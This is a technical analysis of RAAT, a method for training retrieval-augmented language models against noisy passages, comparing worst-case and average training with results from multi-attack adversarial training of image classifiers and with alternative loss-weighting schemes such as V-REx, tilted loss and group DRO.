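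Training on counterfactual examples may also help with other types of noise. In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model to abstain when the passage was random or missing. In the test, it abstained on 27.69% of random passages, but on 99.34% when the training data also included counterfactual passages. Adding examples with random or missing passages to counterfactual training also raised accuracy on counterfactual passages, from 79.63% to 84.98%.

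This is weak evidence for RAAT because Neeman and colleagues trained the model to give the altered answer in a counterfactual passage, whereas RAAT trains it to resist that answer. The first effect also seems fragile. Abdumalikov and colleagues used the same random passages with smaller T5 models, got 98% abstention without counterfactual examples, and found that adding them made no difference.

Together, these experiments suggest that a model needs the least separate training on irrelevant noise beside a golden passage, and the most on counterfactual noise. Worst-case selection should therefore do little harm.

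### RAAT without the spread penalty

The most direct evidence suggests the opposite. Fang and colleagues added the spread penalty to keep the model from overfitting to one type of noise, and also trained a version without it. The table gives F1 and then EM for that version, a version without the classification loss, full RAAT, and average training (RALM-multiple).

| Test context | Average training | Full RAAT | No classification loss | No spread penalty |
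|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 85.47 / 80.17 | 87.15 / 83.07 | 86.76 / 82.77 | 86.87 / 83.03 |
| Irrelevant | 85.27 / 81.20 | 86.80 / 82.73 | 86.45 / 82.27 | 83.92 / 79.86 |
| Relevant | 83.07 / 78.33 | 85.14 / 81.00 | 84.69 / 80.63 | 84.69 / 80.57 |
| Counterfactual | 83.25 / 79.23 | 86.29 / 82.10 | 85.54 / 81.20 | 87.02 / 82.80 |
| Average | 84.27 / 79.73 | 86.35 / 82.23 | 85.86 / 81.71 | 85.63 / 81.57 |

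Removing the classification loss lowered every score a little. Removing the spread penalty lowered F1 with irrelevant noise from 86.80 to 83.92 but raised F1 with counterfactual noise from 86.29 to 87.02. Scores in the other two contexts hardly changed.

Whether this is neglect depends on the comparison with average training:

| Test context | Difference in F1 | Difference in EM | Share of RAAT's updates |
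|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | +3.77 | +3.57 | 35.2% |
| Relevant | +1.62 | +2.24 | 30.1% |
| Golden alone | +1.40 | +2.86 | 19.5% |
| Irrelevant | −1.35 | −1.34 | 15.2% |

Irrelevant noise is the only context in which any version of RAAT did worse than average training, and it's also the one RAAT selected least often. The four differences in F1 follow the order of the selection shares (those in EM don't). This is what one would expect if RAAT neglected the noise types it selected less often. However, the shares come from the run of full RAAT, and the rule may have selected differently without the penalty.

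### How strong the evidence is

The first doubt is whether the 1.34-point deficit is due to chance. Both models answered the same 3,000 questions, so the difference between their EM scores depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the models had answered separate sets of 3,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.0 point, and a deficit of 1.34 would be unremarkable.

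Fang and colleagues don't report how many such questions there were. Suppose there were 300, or 10%. The deficit of 1.34 points is 40 questions, so average training would have won 170 of the 300 and lost 130. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of that difference would be $\sqrt{300} \approx 17$ questions. The deficit is about 2.3 times that, and a difference at least this large would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Across four contexts, the chance of at least one such difference is up to 8%.

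The drop from full RAAT is 2.87 points, or 86 questions. That is about five standard deviations on the same assumption, so it's harder to attribute to chance. The rise with counterfactual noise is only 21 questions, so the apparent trade-off may be just a loss on irrelevant noise, with no real gain to offset it.

These figures leave out variation between training runs, and each version was apparently trained only once. In experiments by Yoran and colleagues, EM on Natural Questions with the top search result had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs. If RAAT's runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.85. Adding the variation from the choice of questions gives a standard error of about 1.0 point. The deficit against average training could then well be chance, but the drop from full RAAT would still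 be nearly three standard errors. This is only a rough guide, because Yoran and colleagues used different models and test sets.

A second problem is that the version without the penalty doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because it kept the classification loss. That loss may have limited the damage from selection, in which case selection alone would do worse. It may also have caused some of the damage, for example by making the model's internal state depend more on the type of noise. The version without the classification loss doesn't settle this, because it kept the penalty. The amount of average training is also uncertain, so the baseline could be too low or too high.

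The score with the golden passage alone is the most puzzling result. RAAT selected that context only 387 more times than the one with irrelevant noise, so if too few updates had lowered the score with irrelevant noise, they should have lowered this one too. Instead, the version without the penalty beat average training by 1.40 F1 with the golden passage alone. Perhaps training on a golden passage beside a misleading one helps the model use the golden passage by itself. But then it should also help when the other passage is irrelevant, as FiD's results suggest.

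Lack of practice can't explain the size of the loss either. Adding an irrelevant passage lowered EM by 3.17 points in the model trained without the penalty, but by only 1.30 points in the model trained on golden passages alone, which had never seen an irrelevant passage in training. If the result is real, training on the other contexts must have done some harm. Perhaps the model learned to treat the second passage as a competing account of the same topic, which hurt it when the passage was about something else. An unlucky run could explain the difference at least as plausibly.

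### An experiment to isolate the effect

A clean test would train each version from the same Llama-2 7B model on the same questions and passages for 9,000 updates, without the penalty or the classification loss. It would compare worst-case selection and average training with two kinds of random selection. Equal random selection would use each context equally often, and matched random selection would use contexts in the same overall proportions as worst-case selection.

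Worst-case selection would be neglecting irrelevant noise if the model's performance on that noise were lower than under average training. The random versions would help explain the drop. A similar drop under matched random selection would mean that irrelevant noise got too few updates. If the drop appeared only under worst-case selection, the cause would be how contexts were assigned to questions. If equal random selection also fell short of average training, part of the problem would be using only one context per update.

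The experiment would need several runs of each version and more test questions. RAG-Bench's filter left 9,900 test questions across the three datasets, of which Fang and colleagues used 3,000. Under the assumptions above, five runs per version on all 9,900 questions would reduce the standard error of a difference to about 0.5 points, which is small enough to detect a true deficit of 1.34 points. Recording all four losses throughout training would also show whether the irrelevant loss rises while the rule selects other contexts.

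Training four more models, each on one type of context, and testing each on all four types would measure transfer directly. For instance, it would show whether a model trained only with counterfactual noise handles an irrelevant passage as well as one trained only on golden passages. If it does worse, training on hard noise can itself make a model easier to distract, and the loss in RAAT's ablation would be more credible.

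## The same choice in image classifiers trained against several attacks

Several years before RAAT, researchers training image classifiers faced the same choice between worst-case selection and average training. An attacker can alter an image in more than one way, and a classifier trained to withstand one kind of alteration often fails on another. In most published comparisons, training on the worst alteration of each image made the classifier better at withstanding the hardest kind but worse at withstanding some other kind.

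Three limits on changes to pixels are common:

- An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel, but each only by a small amount.
- An ℓ1 attack has a limit on the sum of all the changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot.
- An ℓ2 attack has a limit on the square root of the sum of squared changes, which puts it between the other two.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) first trained classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits against one attack at a time. The model trained on ℓ∞ attacks got 91.1% of test digits right under ℓ∞ attacks but only 12.1% under ℓ1 attacks. The model trained on ℓ1 attacks got 78.5% right under ℓ1 attacks and none under ℓ∞ attacks.

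### The max and avg strategies

Tramèr and Boneh then proposed two ways to train against several attacks at once. Let $A_k(x)$ be the image $x$ after attack $k$ has raised its loss as far as it can, with $K$ attacks and $n$ training images. The "max" strategy trains on whichever altered version of each image has the largest loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{k} \; L(\theta, A_k(x_i), y_i)$$

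The "avg" strategy trains on all of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta, A_k(x_i), y_i)$$

With questions in place of images and contexts in place of attacks, max is worst-case selection and avg is average training.

Each strategy has a score that matches its aim. For avg, it is the mean accuracy across the attacks. For max, it is union accuracy, the share of images that the model gets right under every attack. Suppose a model is right on 80% of images under each of two attacks. Its union accuracy is 80% if it fails on the same images under both, but 60% if it fails on entirely different ones.

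Fang and colleagues scored RAAT in each context and averaged the results, the score that matches average training. The union score for RAG-Bench would be the share of questions a model answers correctly in all four contexts.

### Attacks that exclude each other

For some data, no classifier can withstand two attacks at once. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for an artificial task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features. Each weak feature is the label times a small number $\eta$, plus noise with standard deviation 1.

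With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack that shifts every weak feature by 0.04 can make them look as they would under the opposite label, but it hardly changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 attack with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but it can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

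A classifier can withstand the ℓ∞ attack by relying on the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attack by relying on the weak ones, but it can't withstand both. An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack. The classifier can't tell which, so any answer is wrong in one of these cases. The accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, and their average is at most 50%. Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ attacks and rotations.

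Nobody seems to have proved anything similar for types of retrieval noise. The argument requires a single input whose right answer depends on which attack produced it. A prompt with a golden passage and an unrelated one supports only one answer. Contradictory passages come closer to meeting the requirement, since a prompt with one passage for *The Dark Side of the Moon* and one for *Wish You Were Here* looks the same whichever album is correct. But the noise is counterfactual in both cases, so the ambiguity isn't between two types of noise, and a model that remembers the correct album can resolve it.

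A milder conflict is plausible. A model that learns to rely on its memory over a passage will resist false passages better, but it may also reject a golden passage that corrects outdated information.

### Which attack types gain and lose

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) and *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) also compared max and avg on all three pixel attacks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the max model's accuracy minus the avg model's, in percentage points. Bold marks the attack on which the avg model did worst.

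| Experiment | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh, MNIST | −5.0 | −2.3 | **+8.7** | +2.5 |
| Tramèr and Boneh, CIFAR-10 | +1.6 | – | **+1.7** | +1.7 |
| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | −14.2 | +1.8 | **+13.4** | +7.2 |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | **+2.4** | −3.3 | −14.6 | −5.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | **+3.1** | −3.3 | −6.2 | +2.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | **+1.5** | −0.3 | −5.2 | +0.7 |

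In all six experiments, max did better than avg on the attack in bold. In five of them, it also did worse than avg on at least one other attack, often by more than it gained, which is neglect in the sense used for RAAT.

The CIFAR-10 result of Maini and colleagues is the worst for max, because union accuracy, the score max is meant to maximize, also fell, from 40.6% with avg to 34.9% with max. Xiao and colleagues used the same network design and attack limits and found the opposite, with a union accuracy of 46.1% for max and 43.3% for avg over five runs. They also averaged the model's parameters over the course of training, which they credit with 2.67 points of the max result. The two papers used different tests, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but max seems to depend heavily on how well the rest of the training works.

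Part of the problem with max is how it searches for the worst alteration. An attack works in small steps, each of which changes the pixels in a direction that raises the loss and then brings the total change back within the limit. Max runs a separate search for each attack type and compares only the end results. Maini and colleagues combined the searches in multi steepest descent, which tries one move of each type at every step and keeps the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 48.0% under ℓ∞ attacks, 64.3% under ℓ2 and 53.0% under ℓ1, with a union accuracy of 47.0%. It beat max on every attack type on both datasets, so some of the harm done by max came from a weak search rather than from the aim of minimizing the worst loss. With the better-trained models of Xiao and colleagues, multi steepest descent beat max by less than a point in union accuracy on CIFAR-10.

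A model can also learn to defeat the search without becoming robust. Tramèr and Boneh found that their digit classifiers ignored pixel changes below a threshold. This left the gradient at zero, so gradient-based attacks had no direction to follow. Their max model classified 75.7% of digits correctly under a gradient-based ℓ2 attack but 59.7% under one that doesn't use gradients.

Xiao and colleagues also tried weighting each attack in inverse proportion to its loss, the reverse of max. They treat a high loss as a sign of a sharply curved loss surface, on which large steps overshoot. On CIFAR-10, this method nearly matched max on union accuracy (46.05% against 46.08%) and beat it by 9 points under ℓ1 attacks. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training is most needed where the loss is highest.

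### When one attack dominates

If one attack has the largest loss on nearly every image, max becomes training against that attack alone. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (Sun, Li and Lin, 2021) showed this by training against three attacks and gradually strengthening the first: small changes to pixels, local distortions of the image, and rotations combined with shifts. As the pixel attack grew stronger, the max model's accuracy under all three attacks approached that of a model trained only on the pixel attack.

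Max was already uneven at milder attack strengths. The scores below are accuracies averaged over several strengths. Caltech-256 is a set of object photographs.

| Dataset | Training | Pixel changes | Local distortion | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | avg | 92.7 | 48.5 | 88.8 |
| MNIST | max | 65.2 | 53.0 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | avg | 49.7 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | max | 52.0 | 85.3 | 40.1 |
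| Caltech-256 | avg | 71.6 | 86.7 | 53.7 |
| Caltech-256 | max | 59.8 | 65.9 | 64.6 |

Here too, max always did better than avg on the attack type where avg did worst, but it did up to 37 points worse on another type.

Training on the average loss can have the same problem, because a large loss often has a large gradient, which can dominate the average. When Sun and colleagues used a stronger pixel attack on CIFAR-10, the avg model's score under rotation fell from 65.0 to 51.4, lower than the 57.3 of a model with no adversarial training. They got 59.7 under rotation, with nearly the same scores on the other two attacks, by adjusting the weight on each loss during training to keep the weighted losses close together.

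Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, looked for a compromise between max and avg. Their method chooses weights $w_k$ that add up to 1 and maximize

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(w_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

where $L_k$ is the loss under attack $k$. With $\gamma = 0$, all the weight goes to the largest loss, as in max, and they warn that this makes training unstable. As $\gamma$ grows, the weights approach those of avg. On MNIST with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, the learned weights raised a small network's accuracy from 75.1% to 76.0% under ℓ∞ and from 79.0% to 79.2% under ℓ2. Union accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%. Neither attack type lost ground, but the gains were small, and without a plain max model in the comparison it's unclear whether the compromise was necessary.

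### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The trade-off between attack types remains a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, reports that the accuracy of ten published robust models fell by an average of 23.5 points when the test moved from ℓ∞ attacks to the worst of several types. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use a network that sends each image to one of several specialized parts, so that one set of parameters doesn't have to handle every attack. This raised union accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.37 points over the best earlier method they tested.

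*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent comparison for RAAT and includes a random choice of attack. It trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, spatial distortion and recolouring.

| Training | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 54.18 | 37.44 | 61.09 |
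| Avg | 54.50 | 30.39 | 51.55 |
| One random attack per batch | 54.27 | 30.76 | 13.15 |

Random choice did as well as avg and took about a quarter as long. Max had nearly the same average accuracy as the other two, but its union accuracy was about 7 points higher. If the same held for retrieval, picking a context at random would match average training in much less time, and the benefit of worst-case selection would appear only in the union score, which Fang and colleagues didn't report.

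Dai and colleagues also measured what happens when training drops an attack type. When they fine-tuned a model trained on ℓ2 attacks only on spatial distortion, its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they added a penalty on the distance between the model's outputs for the original and altered images, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. They proved that these distances limit how much the losses under two attacks can differ. RAAT's spread penalty acts on the losses instead, but this experiment makes it more plausible that a penalty of this kind can protect types that training skips.

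### What applies to retrieval noise

RAAT's published scores don't follow the pattern in images. In nine comparisons by Tramèr and Boneh, Maini and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues, max training lowered the average across attack types six times and never raised it by more than 1.6 points. RAAT beat average training by 2.5 points of EM and did better in all four contexts. The version without the spread penalty fits the image results better, since it did worse than average training only on irrelevant noise, where average training had its highest EM.

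There are good reasons to expect less conflict in retrieval. An attack on an image damages the evidence that the classifier needs, whereas a noise passage leaves the golden passage intact. An image model trained on several attacks can do worse against each one than a specialist trained on that attack alone, though this doesn't always happen. The max model of Tramèr and Boneh got 71.7% of digits right under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 91.1% for the ℓ∞ specialist. On CIFAR-10, however, the avg model of Maini and colleagues got 65.0% right under ℓ2 attacks, while their ℓ2 specialist got 61.6%. In RAG-Bench, the model trained on all four contexts did better with a golden passage alone than the model trained only on golden passages, although it also had more training examples.

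RAAT also avoids the search problem, because it only compares the losses on four fixed texts and so always finds the highest of them. Multi steepest descent would have a counterpart only in a method that rewrote the passages during training. But with fixed passages, a model may learn the quirks of how ChatGPT invents wrong answers, and a test built with the same procedure wouldn't reveal this.

Training could collapse onto one type of retrieval noise, but RAAT was far from this, using counterfactual noise in only 35.2% of updates. Counterfactual passages that were more misleading would raise that share.

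A more immediate concern is that RAAT never trains on more than one noise passage at a time, while a real search can return an off-topic passage, an unhelpful one and a false one together. Tramèr and Boneh tested combined attacks on their CIFAR-10 max model, which was trained on ℓ∞ attacks and rotations, by applying a weaker version of both to the same image. Accuracy was 65.7% under the worse of the two separate attacks and 56.0% under the combination.

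## Other ways to weight the noise types

Worst-case selection is one of many ways to turn four losses into a training step. Each way amounts to a set of weights on the four gradients. Suppose again that the loss is 0.4 with the golden passage alone, 0.5 with irrelevant noise, 1.1 with relevant noise and 1.3 with counterfactual noise. Average training gives each gradient a weight of 0.25, while worst-case selection gives the counterfactual gradient a weight of 1 and the others 0. RAAT's spread penalty changes the weights, so RAAT uses neither set.

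### The gradient of the spread penalty

RAAT adds to the largest loss a tenth of the squared gap between the largest and the smallest. If $\Delta = \mathcal{L}'_{\max} - \mathcal{L}'_{\min}$ is the gap, the gradient of the sum is

$$\nabla_\theta\big(\mathcal{L}'_{\max} + 0.1\,\Delta^2\big) = (1 + 0.2\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}'_{\max} \;-\; 0.2\Delta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}'_{\min}$$

In the example the gap is 0.9, so the counterfactual context gets a weight of 1.18 and the context with only the golden passage gets −0.18. The other two contexts get a weight of zero. A negative weight pushes the parameters toward a higher loss on that context.

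Fang and colleagues say the penalty reduces the risk of overfitting to one type of noise, but it can also favor a worse model, because raising the smallest loss shrinks the gap just as lowering the largest does. A model whose loss is 1.3 in all four contexts does worse than the example model in three contexts and no better in the fourth. Yet its penalized loss is lower, at 1.3 against 1.381. Any positive weight on the penalty gives the same ranking.

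The smallest loss may still fall during training. If the two gradients have the same length, a small step lowers both losses whenever the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.18/1.18, or about 0.15. The cosine is probably higher than that because the contexts have so much in common. In that case, the negative weight only slows improvement on the easiest context.

The penalty's effect also grows with the gap. With a gap of 0.1, the weights are 1.02 and −0.02, which is almost plain selection. With a gap of 3, on a question where one noise passage misleads the model badly, they are 1.6 and −0.6. So the penalty has most of its effect on a minority of questions.

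It is hard to see how such a penalty could protect irrelevant noise, yet in the ablation the scores with irrelevant noise were clearly higher with the penalty than without it. If irrelevant noise has one of the two middle losses, it gets a weight of zero, and if it has the smallest, its weight is negative. Writing $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$ for the two gradients, the step in the example is

$$1.18\,g_{\max} - 0.18\,g_{\min} = g_{\max} + 0.18\,(g_{\max} - g_{\min})$$

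The added part contains only what distinguishes the hardest context from the easiest, so it makes training more specific to the selected noise type, which is the opposite of the stated purpose.

The penalty brings the losses closer together, which may indirectly give more training to a context that rarely had the highest loss, because it could then have the highest loss more often. Comparing how often each context is selected with and without the penalty would show whether this happened.

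The calculation assumes that the gradient flows through the smallest loss as well as the largest, which the published equations allow. A program could instead treat the smallest loss as a constant. The negative weight would then disappear, and the penalty would only enlarge the step on the selected context, from 1 to 1.18. This version would be even less likely to help with irrelevant noise. Anyone who reruns the training code that Fang and colleagues published should check which version it uses.

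### Penalizing the variance of all the losses

A penalty can involve all four losses instead of just two. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposed one for models that must work on data from unfamiliar sources. The method, V-REx, minimizes the sum of the losses on the different sources plus a multiple of their variance. For $m$ types of context, with $L_k$ the average loss under context $k$, this is

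$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} L_k + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_m)$$

and the gradient of $L_k$ has the weight

$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\,(L_k - \bar L)$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean of the losses. Contexts with above-average losses get more than 1 and the others get less. The mean is 0.825 in the example, which gives these weights:

| $\beta$ | Golden alone | Irrelevant | Relevant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
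| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| 10 | −1.13 | −0.63 | 2.38 | 3.38 |

With $\beta = 1$, V-REx only mildly adjusts average training, and every context still trains the model directly. But the smallest weight becomes negative once $\beta$ exceeds about 4.7. V-REx also ranks the two models from the previous section more sensibly, since its objective is 3.45 for the uneven model and 5.2 for the one with a loss of 1.3 everywhere. The order reverses only if $\beta$ is above about 13.

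V-REx can raise the lowest losses by design. One test of the method used coloured handwritten digits. In the training data, a digit's colour predicted its label better than its shape did, but this link was stronger in one of the two training sets. A model that relied on colour therefore had unequal losses on the two sets. Forcing the losses to be equal made the model use shape, which helped when the test data reversed the link between colour and label.

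Something similar could happen in retrieval. A model that copies whatever album title it finds will do well with the golden passage alone and badly when a counterfactual passage is added, so the gap between the two losses is a sign of copying. But a model that ignored the passages and answered from memory would have no gap either, and it would not benefit from retrieval.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also warns that the method doesn't distinguish a poorly learned source from an inherently noisy one, so it may make a model equally bad on all sources. Contradictory passages may well be inherently harder than a single correct one. If so, a large $\beta$ would make the model worse with clean passages to match its performance with contradictory ones.

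The same work has a harsher variant, MM-REx, that sets a minimum weight for each source and gives the rest to the worst one. With a minimum of −0.06 and four contexts, the worst gets 1.18 and the other three get −0.06 each. RAAT's penalty also gave the worst context 1.18 but put the whole −0.18 on one other context. A positive minimum would keep training from ever skipping a context completely. At 0.1, the weights would be 0.7 for counterfactual noise and 0.1 for each of the others.

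V-REx compares the noise types' average losses over many questions, while RAAT compares their losses on each question. In the earlier two-question example, both noise types have the same average loss, so the variance is zero and V-REx reduces to average training. RAAT's penalty is 0.324 on each question, because the two losses are 2.0 and 0.2.

Ding and colleagues adapted V-REx to retrieval by treating golden passages, ordinary search results and noisy results as separate sources. They call it IRM in their tables, which is the name of a related method. They don't report $\beta$, so it's unclear whether their training was close to plain averaging or raised the lowest losses.

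### Soft weights

Selection has an abrupt boundary. If the relevant and counterfactual losses are 1.10 and 1.11, all the weight goes to counterfactual noise, and a tiny change moves all of it to relevant noise. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study a smooth version of the maximum, the tilted loss:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{\,t L_k}\Big)$$

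As the parameter $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the average loss, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss. Negative values of $t$ favor the smallest losses. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the individual losses, with weights proportional to $e^{tL_k}$.

With $t = 2$, the four exponentials in the example are 2.23, 2.72, 9.03 and 13.46. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.08, 0.10, 0.33 and 0.49. The two harder noise types get most of the training, but the easier contexts keep a small share. The tilted loss is 0.96, between the average of 0.825 and the maximum of 1.3.

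Group DRO's weights are also exponential, but they accumulate losses over training steps, while the tilted loss keeps $t$ fixed. If the losses stayed the same, a step size of 0.1 would match a tilt of 2 after 20 steps and a tilt of 10 after 100.

In the earlier example, the relevant and counterfactual losses were tied at 1.1, and a step on the counterfactual loss alone raised the relevant loss to 1.2. Soft weights solve this problem because the tilted loss gives tied contexts equal weights. A step of the same size then lowers the relevant loss to 1.05 and the counterfactual loss to 0.9.

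They also respond less to unimportant differences. Suppose training has reduced all four losses to a tenth of their original values, to 0.04, 0.05, 0.11 and 0.13. Selection still puts all the weight on counterfactual noise. With $t = 2$ the weights are 0.23, 0.23, 0.26 and 0.27, so training is close to a plain average. This seems appropriate for a model that answers correctly in every context, although a researcher would have to raise $t$ to keep working on the hardest type.

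Choosing $t$ means deciding how much higher an average loss to accept for a lower maximum loss. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* includes a theorem that, as $t$ increases from zero, the largest loss at the solution minimizing the tilted loss never rises and the average loss never falls. Large values of $t$ also make optimization harder because the curvature of the tilted loss grows in proportion to $t$, so a step size that is safe at $t = 2$ may overshoot at $t = 20$. Much of the theory by Li and colleagues assumes simple models such as logistic regression, though they also report good results with neural networks.

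It's unclear how much soft weights would change in RAAT. Selection is abrupt for each question, but different questions have different worst contexts, so every context already received between 15% and 35% of the updates over the whole run. Soft weights would mainly spread the training within each question. They would also raise the computation to that of average training, because every context would need a gradient. An alternative is to pick one context at random, with probabilities of 0.08, 0.10, 0.33 and 0.49, and train only on that. This needs only one backward pass per question and gives the same gradient as the tilted loss on average.

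### When the group weights collapse

Exponential weights on whole groups can still concentrate on a few of them. This happened when Panaganti and colleagues applied group DRO to reinforcement learning in a small experiment on mathematics problems. They measured the share of problems in the worst group that the model solved on the first attempt.

| Training | Worst-group score | Groups with substantial weight |
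|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.92 | – |
| Class-based group DRO | 37.7 | about 12 |
| Group DRO with debiased estimates | 39.6 | about 24 |

The debiased method is meant to remove the bias that comes from how common each group is. If a method adds up each group's losses in a batch, a group with 40% of the problems and a mean loss of 0.5 contributes 0.20 after dividing by the batch size. A group with 5% of the problems and a mean loss of 1.3 contributes only 0.065, even though its problems are much harder. The debiased method instead uses the mean loss within each group and smooths it over time, so that one unusual batch has little influence. It then computes exponential weights and mixes them with equal weights.

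The mixing guarantees every group a minimum share of the weight. If a fifth of the weight in the retrieval example were split equally and the rest followed the tilted loss with $t = 2$, the four weights would be 0.11, 0.13, 0.31 and 0.44.

Spreading the weight more widely seems to have helped the worst group, but the experiment was only a toy study, and Panaganti and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs. The smoothing might have helped as much as the correction for frequency. The correction would have no effect on RAG-Bench, because its noise types are equally common.

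Panaganti and colleagues also explain that the exponential weights are the best choice for an adversary that maximizes the weighted loss plus an entropy bonus for spreading its weight across groups. The resulting objective is at least the largest group loss and exceeds it by at most $\log(B)/\eta$, where $B$ is the number of groups and $\eta$ corresponds to $t$. With four noise types, the excess is at most 0.69 for $\eta = 2$ and 0.07 for $\eta = 20$.

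Random variation in the losses causes a related problem. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter student model to imitate separate expert models for mathematics, programming and following instructions. The loss measured how far the student's token probabilities were from the expert's. When they applied ordinary group DRO to the three subjects, the worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps. On more than half of the steps without a loss spike, the gap between the worst subject and the next was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. When the programming loss spiked to about 30 times its usual level, that subject's weight rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, even after programming was no longer the worst subject.

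RAAT's selection avoids the lingering effect because it doesn't use earlier losses. It also computes the four losses for a question exactly, without sampling. But a difference between those losses can still determine the whole update even when it means little.

### High losses that training can't reduce

All the rules so far give more weight to a higher loss, on the assumption that more training would lower it. That assumption fails if the reference answer is wrong or the question can't be answered from its context.

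In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tested this with a simple classifier and three groups of artificial data. Two groups had 450 examples each and the third had 100. They flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. The classifier was too simple to memorize the wrong labels, so the loss on that group stayed the highest, and group DRO ended up training on it alone. Group DRO's test loss on the worst group was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for their own method, and its solutions varied far more between runs. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits and a neural network, accuracy on the worst group was 85.9% for group DRO and 88.8% for their method.

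In retrieval, a wrong reference answer usually raises all four losses, so errors that affect just one context matter more. For example, the passage about the compilation *Echoes* counts as relevant noise although it supports a second correct answer. The model may give *Echoes* a high probability, which raises the loss for *The Dark Side of the Moon* and makes worst-case selection likely to choose this context. Contradictory passages can cause a similar problem.

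One remedy is to discard the highest losses. Piratla and colleagues describe DORO in roughly these terms, as a form of DRO that isolates examples with a high training loss to limit the effect of outliers. Discarding the highest loss among the four contexts of one question would defeat the purpose of RAAT. The model would train on the relevant-noise loss of 1.1 instead of the counterfactual loss of 1.3, and it would never train on a noise type that always had the highest loss.

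It makes more sense to discard whole questions. Consider two questions with the following invented losses:

| Question | Golden alone | Irrelevant | Relevant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answer | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Very misleading false passage | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 |

Their largest losses are almost equal, so a rule based on the largest loss would treat them alike. The loss computed with only the golden passage distinguishes them, because a wrong reference answer raises it but a misleading noise passage doesn't. A filter on this loss would keep the second question, which is the kind robust training needs. But it would also remove some questions that are merely difficult, and miss errors confined to a single noise passage, like the one about *Echoes*.

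The tilted loss can serve as a gentler version of the filter. Li and colleagues extend it to two levels to handle wrong labels and unbalanced groups at once. For retrieval, the inner level could use $t = 2$ to emphasize each question's harder contexts, and the outer level could use a negative value to reduce the weight of questions with very high losses. With an outer value of −1, a question with a tilted loss of 0.96 would get 98% of the weight and one with a tilted loss of 5 would get 2%.

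### Excess loss over a reference

A method can estimate how much of a high loss is avoidable, rather than discard the loss. It subtracts a reference model's loss in the same context and uses the difference, the excess loss, to choose what to train on. Suppose the reference losses in the running example are as follows.

| Context | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden alone | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
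| With irrelevant noise | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| With relevant noise | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| With counterfactual noise | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Selecting by excess loss chooses relevant noise. Counterfactual noise has the highest loss but the lowest excess loss, because the reference model's loss on it is almost as high. With soft weights and $t = 2$, the four contexts get weights of 0.22, 0.22, 0.39 and 0.18.

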